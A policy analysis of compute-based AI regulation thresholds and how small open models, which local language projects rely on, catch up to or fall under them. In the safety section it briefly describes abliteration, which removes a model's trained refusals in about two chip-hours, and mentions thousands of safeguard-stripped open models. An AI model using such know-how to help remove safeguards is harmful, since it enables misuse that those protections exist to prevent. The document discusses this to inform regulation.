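Developers have improved small models largely by training them on more text. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, and Alibaba trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens, so for a model of roughly this size it rose from 8.4 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a 21-fold increase in under two years.

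The table shows how much text a model of each size would need to reach the two main thresholds.

| Parameters | Example | Tokens to reach 10^25 (trillions) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Gemma 3 4B | 417 | 4,170 |
| 14.8 billion | Qwen3-14B | 113 | 1,126 |
| 27 billion | Qwen3.8 27B | 62 | 617 |
| 32.8 billion | Qwen3-32B | 51 | 508 |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 238 |

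Qwen3-32B would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations if Alibaba had trained it on about 51 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion. The newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 would pass it at 62 trillion, less than twice what Alibaba used for Qwen3. A developer could therefore exceed the threshold with a model of this size without doing anything unusual.

Small models are less likely to pass 10^26, because that much compute costs about $350 million at the chip speed and price assumed earlier. A company would have little reason to spend this on a small model it gives away when the same money would train a much more capable large one.

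Reinforcement learning adds compute without needing more text, so a shortage of text won't necessarily stop training compute from growing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of R1's compute after pretraining. The same share would bring Qwen3-32B's total to about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. If half the compute came after pretraining, the total would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, over the EU's threshold but only a seventh of 10^26.

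Developers can also improve small models without spending more, for example by distilling them from larger ones, as Mistral did.

### How many models will pass each threshold

Kumar and Manning made yearly forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated how much compute developers would have for training, then divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the actual counts fell within its 90 percent ranges. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

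| Models counted | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a tenth of the largest training run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reaches a similar number by another method. The research group, which tracks trends in AI, expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 estimate ranged from 61 in the low scenario to 528 in the high one, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many train models near the frontier.

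Most of these will be large models, so the forecasts don't mean that 80 small base models will need licences by 2028. They do show how a fixed threshold falls further below the frontier over time. In 2023 the largest training run used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. Kumar and Manning expect about three models above 10^28 by the end of 2028, each of which would exceed the threshold more than a thousandfold.

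The forecasts are less useful for low thresholds, because both draw on a database of notable models and many small models don't qualify. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. A threshold set that low would therefore cover many models that the forecasts leave out.

### How quickly small models catch up

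Better training methods and better data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls in a year. If a model needed C1 at the start, one with the same ability needs C1/g^t after t years. Setting this equal to the compute of a smaller model, C2, gives the time it takes to catch up:

t = log(C1/C2) / log(g)

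A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 31 times the 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP of Qwen3-14B. At g = 3, the wait is 1.49/0.48, or about 3.1 years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The next table shows the wait for that range.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
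| Qwen3-32B | 7.1 × 10^24 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Kano team's 8B example | 7.2 × 10^23 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.6 × 10^22 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

These rows describe new models trained with the same compute as the old ones, since a published model doesn't improve by itself. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. A new model trained with as much compute as Qwen3-14B would match Grok-3 by about August 2026 at g = 10, or in spring 2028 at g = 3.

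Comparing two real models suggests that the slower pace is too cautious. In scores collected by Epoch AI, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 49 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 74 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge. Qwen3-14B, released just under a year later, scored 60 and 77 percent in its reasoning mode. Kumar and Manning put GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 12 times as much as Qwen3-14B's. A twelvefold reduction in training compute over that time implies a g of about 13.

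Not all of that reduction in training compute came from better training methods. Qwen3-14B writes out long reasoning before it answers, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Alibaba also used larger models to teach it, and the figure doesn't include the compute used to train those models. The combined effect is still what matters for a release rule, because people can misuse a model's abilities regardless of where they came from.

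Epoch AI also measured the delay directly, finding in August 2025 that the best open models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Longterm Wiki's summary of the study gives delays of 7 months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, 6 on a combined index, and 12 on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It says the card can run models of up to about 40 billion parameters. A model that size would need 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than 400 trillion to reach 10^26.

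The real delay is probably longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, as Epoch AI warns. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of small models, the delay would be one to two years.

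A small model can also catch up in English without catching up in Luganda. Sunflower 14B, the Ugandan model built on Qwen3-14B, scored far below GPT-4o on knowledge questions in African languages. So a small model might become good enough at hacking to meet a capability threshold while still far behind in the languages local teams need.

### Missed by one threshold, covered by another

A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not cover any of these small models, however capable they became. A capability threshold would cover them once they passed the relevant test. If the test measured a capability that frontier models have only just gained, small models might pass it in one to three years.

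A government that set a compute threshold to prevent a particular danger would then come under pressure to lower it. *The Closing Window* argues that governments must lower the threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. A threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall as follows.

| Years later | Threshold at g = 3 | Threshold at g = 10 | Local projects' base models with more compute than that |
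|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | None at either pace |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | None at g = 3; those of Sunflower, SEA-LION v4 27B and Latam-GPT at g = 10 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | Those of Sunflower 32B and Latam-GPT at g = 3; nearly all at g = 10 |

The old base models would stay public, but their successors would need permission if developers used as much compute to train them. The threshold would also cover many harmless models. Cohere's Tiny Aya, which is good at translation and weak at mathematics, took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, which is above the last figure in the table. A regulator can use compute to estimate how capable a model could be if its developer used the best methods and aimed for the dangerous ability, but someone building a model to translate Hausa does neither.

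Lowering the thresholds may not work for long. *The Closing Window* notes that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors, and that compute rules would fail altogether if one consumer graphics card were enough.

Some treaty proposals start with a low threshold for this reason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the 3 × 10^24 used for DeepSeek-V3, partly as a buffer against better methods. Between 50 and 100 models already exceeded that limit in mid-2025. The treaty body would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and could adjust the limits. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, which would keep g low and reduce the pressure to lower the threshold, but that research also makes small models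 better for the team in Kano.

Erben and colleagues prefer to leave the spread of older abilities to other rules. They recommend using compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and treat lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would cover so many older systems. Much of this dispute depends on a question they raise, whether a threshold is meant to give early warning of new abilities or to control every model that has them. A regulator can ignore small models if the goal is early warning, but controlling a dangerous ability means regulating every model that has it, whatever its size.

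A rule based on traits could cover small models even sooner if it set no minimum level of ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. An article in *Reason* (November 2026) objects to the bill under the title "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". The bill has not become law, and its reach would depend on how courts and officials read each trait. If one trait were the ability to help improve AI systems, the 8-billion-parameter model described earlier could arguably have it, because it beat much larger models at speeding up programs for graphics chips.

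### The safety case for covering small models

A small model with a dangerous ability is in some ways harder to control than a large one, because people can run it offline on a gaming card, where nobody can monitor how they use it. If a model needs 64 chips, a hosting company can monitor how its customers use the model and close an account.

Built-in safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models from which users have removed the safeguards, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Removing safeguards can take very little computing. *Thomson* lists one trial of abliteration, a technique that suppresses a model's trained refusals. The trial used eight chips for 15 minutes, which is two chip-hours, or $10 at the price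 assumed earlier. Thomson's developers were adapting a model for national use, but people with worse intentions can use the same technique.

The US restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, reportedly because of its hacking abilities. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* forecasts that open models small enough for an ordinary laptop will reach Fable 5's level by 2029. If that is right, a permanent exemption for small models would let anyone download a model as capable as one the US government had thought too dangerous for foreigners to use even on Anthropic's own servers.

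This argument weakens over time for some dangers. Erben and colleagues point out that a model may become less risky as society builds up resilience and other AI systems help with defence. By the time a model that runs on a laptop can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders will have had larger models that can find it for a year or more. They may have fixed most of these flaws, at least in software that somebody still maintains. Defences against biological weapons take longer to build, so the case for restricting a small model is stronger if it gives real help with such weapons.

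The Kano team would be somewhat worse off either way. A base model's abilities are released together, and the model that learned to write attack software may also be the best small one in Hausa. If its developer isn't allowed to publish it, the team loses the model's Hausa ability as well.

### Who can move a threshold

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission says it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the AI Act gives no formula for updating it.

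So far, the pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold for "systemic" AI models. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a procedure for developers to show that a model above the threshold should not count as systemic. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26, because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

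The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

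Staffing gives it another reason to raise the threshold. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about two models above 10^25 for each staff member by the end of the year. A threshold of 10^26 would leave two models for every three people. Some of these models will never be sold in Europe, but the unit could examine far fewer of them closely under the present threshold.

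In questions and answers published by CCTV News, the spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that officials would promptly remove technology from the catalogue once it was no longer advanced. The promise includes no timetable and no definition of "advanced". China's ministries have revised their catalogue several times since 2001, adding and removing entries.

Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2028 would be about as far behind the frontier as one trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP is now, which is less compute than Alibaba used for Qwen3-32B. Leaving a 10^26 FLOP threshold unchanged for two years would therefore have about the same effect on which models it covers as lowering it to 5 × 10^24 FLOP today.

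### Two American precedents

The United States has had this problem before, with export limits on computers. From 1996, American companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in countries such as China and India without a licence. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999 and to 190,000 by 2002, 27 times the original figure.

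Officials were often late to raise the speed thresholds for computer exports, and a 1997 law delayed some increases by 180 days so that Congress could review them. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released in 1999, was fast enough to come under the export restrictions. Until the threshold rose, an ordinary computer could remain restricted for a buyer in India.

Chip limits, by contrast, expanded to cover more products. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, which it could still sell there. A year later the department dropped the connection test and added one for computing performance relative to a chip's area. The revised rule covered the A800, the H800, and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card.

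Officials raised the limit in the 1990s because they saw that computers above it were becoming harmless and easy to buy elsewhere. They tightened the rule in 2023 because they saw chips below the limit doing what it was meant to prevent. Regulators could react either way to small AI models. If they mostly see ordinary models crossing a fixed threshold, they will probably raise it. If a 30-billion-parameter model is used in a serious attack, they may well tighten the rule as the Commerce Department did, and the change could also cover a model that local teams use, as the 2023 change covered the gaming card.

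### Whether a top-ten test stays at the top

A ranking doesn't need updating because it always covers the top ten models on each measure. How long a model stays in the top ten depends on how quickly others overtake it. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. If each one beat every earlier model, a model that started in first place would leave the top ten after about eight months. In practice, some new models won't beat all earlier ones, so some models would stay longer.

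China's draft weakens this automatic release by adding fixed tests. A model with 2.5 trillion parameters would still need a licence after falling to fortieth place, until officials changed the parameter limit or removed the entry.

Ranking models by use could keep small models covered for years, since popular ones can stay popular that long. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research service, proposes a similar approach. It would measure how widely people use a model, on the reasoning that biases matter more when a model has many users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that this could bring more developers under regulation and extend oversight beyond frontier models. Small Qwen and Gemma models would be obvious candidates. For bias, testing and documentation seem more sensible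 than a limit on release, because a ban on publishing popular models would penalize developers for making useful ones.

### Remedies

Tying the threshold to the largest training run would keep the number of covered models steady and leave small ones out, but it would do little about danger. In the earlier example, the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold was a tenth of that. If the largest run grew 4.5-fold a year, the threshold would rise about twentyfold in two years. At g = 3, training would also become nine times as efficient over that period, so a developer could publish a model equivalent to one originally trained with about 180 times the compute of the first limit.

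Erben and colleagues also object, on practical grounds, that a developer planning a training run of several months can't be sure where the threshold will be when the run ends. They add that a leading company could move the threshold in its favour by disclosing or hiding its largest run.

Comparing a new model with ones that are already public has a similar weakness. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target, because each release makes the next one easier to justify.

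A size floor would exempt every model below a set number of parameters. A floor of 40 billion would exempt the base models of nearly all the local projects described earlier, and a team could check a model's size before downloading it. Developers would also have a reason to put their best work into models just under the floor, which would suit local teams. But the floor would exempt the same models that Epoch AI found to be 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. A safer version would exempt small models by default and let a regulator restrict one only after showing that it had a specific dangerous ability. The regulator would then pay for testing, which matters to public developers such as those behind Switzerland's Apertus.

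A restriction with an expiry date would end after a set period, such as 12 months, unless officials renewed it with evidence. Local teams would know the longest they might have to wait. A 12-month delay would put a project like SEA-LION roughly one generation of base models behind, and it would give defenders a year to prepare. An expiry date works poorly for dangers that a year of preparation won't reduce, and officials might renew restrictions out of habit.

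Exempting adapted models would protect what local teams add to a base model, though whether they need the exemption depends on the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one treaty proposal that would prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of training after pretraining. The Kano team used about a thousandth of that. *Thomson*'s two models, at 1.6 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, would exceed the limit if the treaty counted their training as training after pretraining. An exemption based on the amount of compute would also cover stripping out a model's safeguards, which takes two chip-hours, so the exemption should free local developers from paperwork without excusing misuse. It would not help if nobody could publish the base model.

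Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by publishing a version of the base model without the dangerous ability. Özcan and colleagues describe methods that erase selected knowledge from a model, though critics say these can damage useful skills or fail against determined users. Developers could also leave the relevant material out of the training text. The Kano team would lose nothing if its model had never learned to write attack software, but it would have to be more careful with a model whose developer had removed knowledge about viruses, because nurses ask about those.
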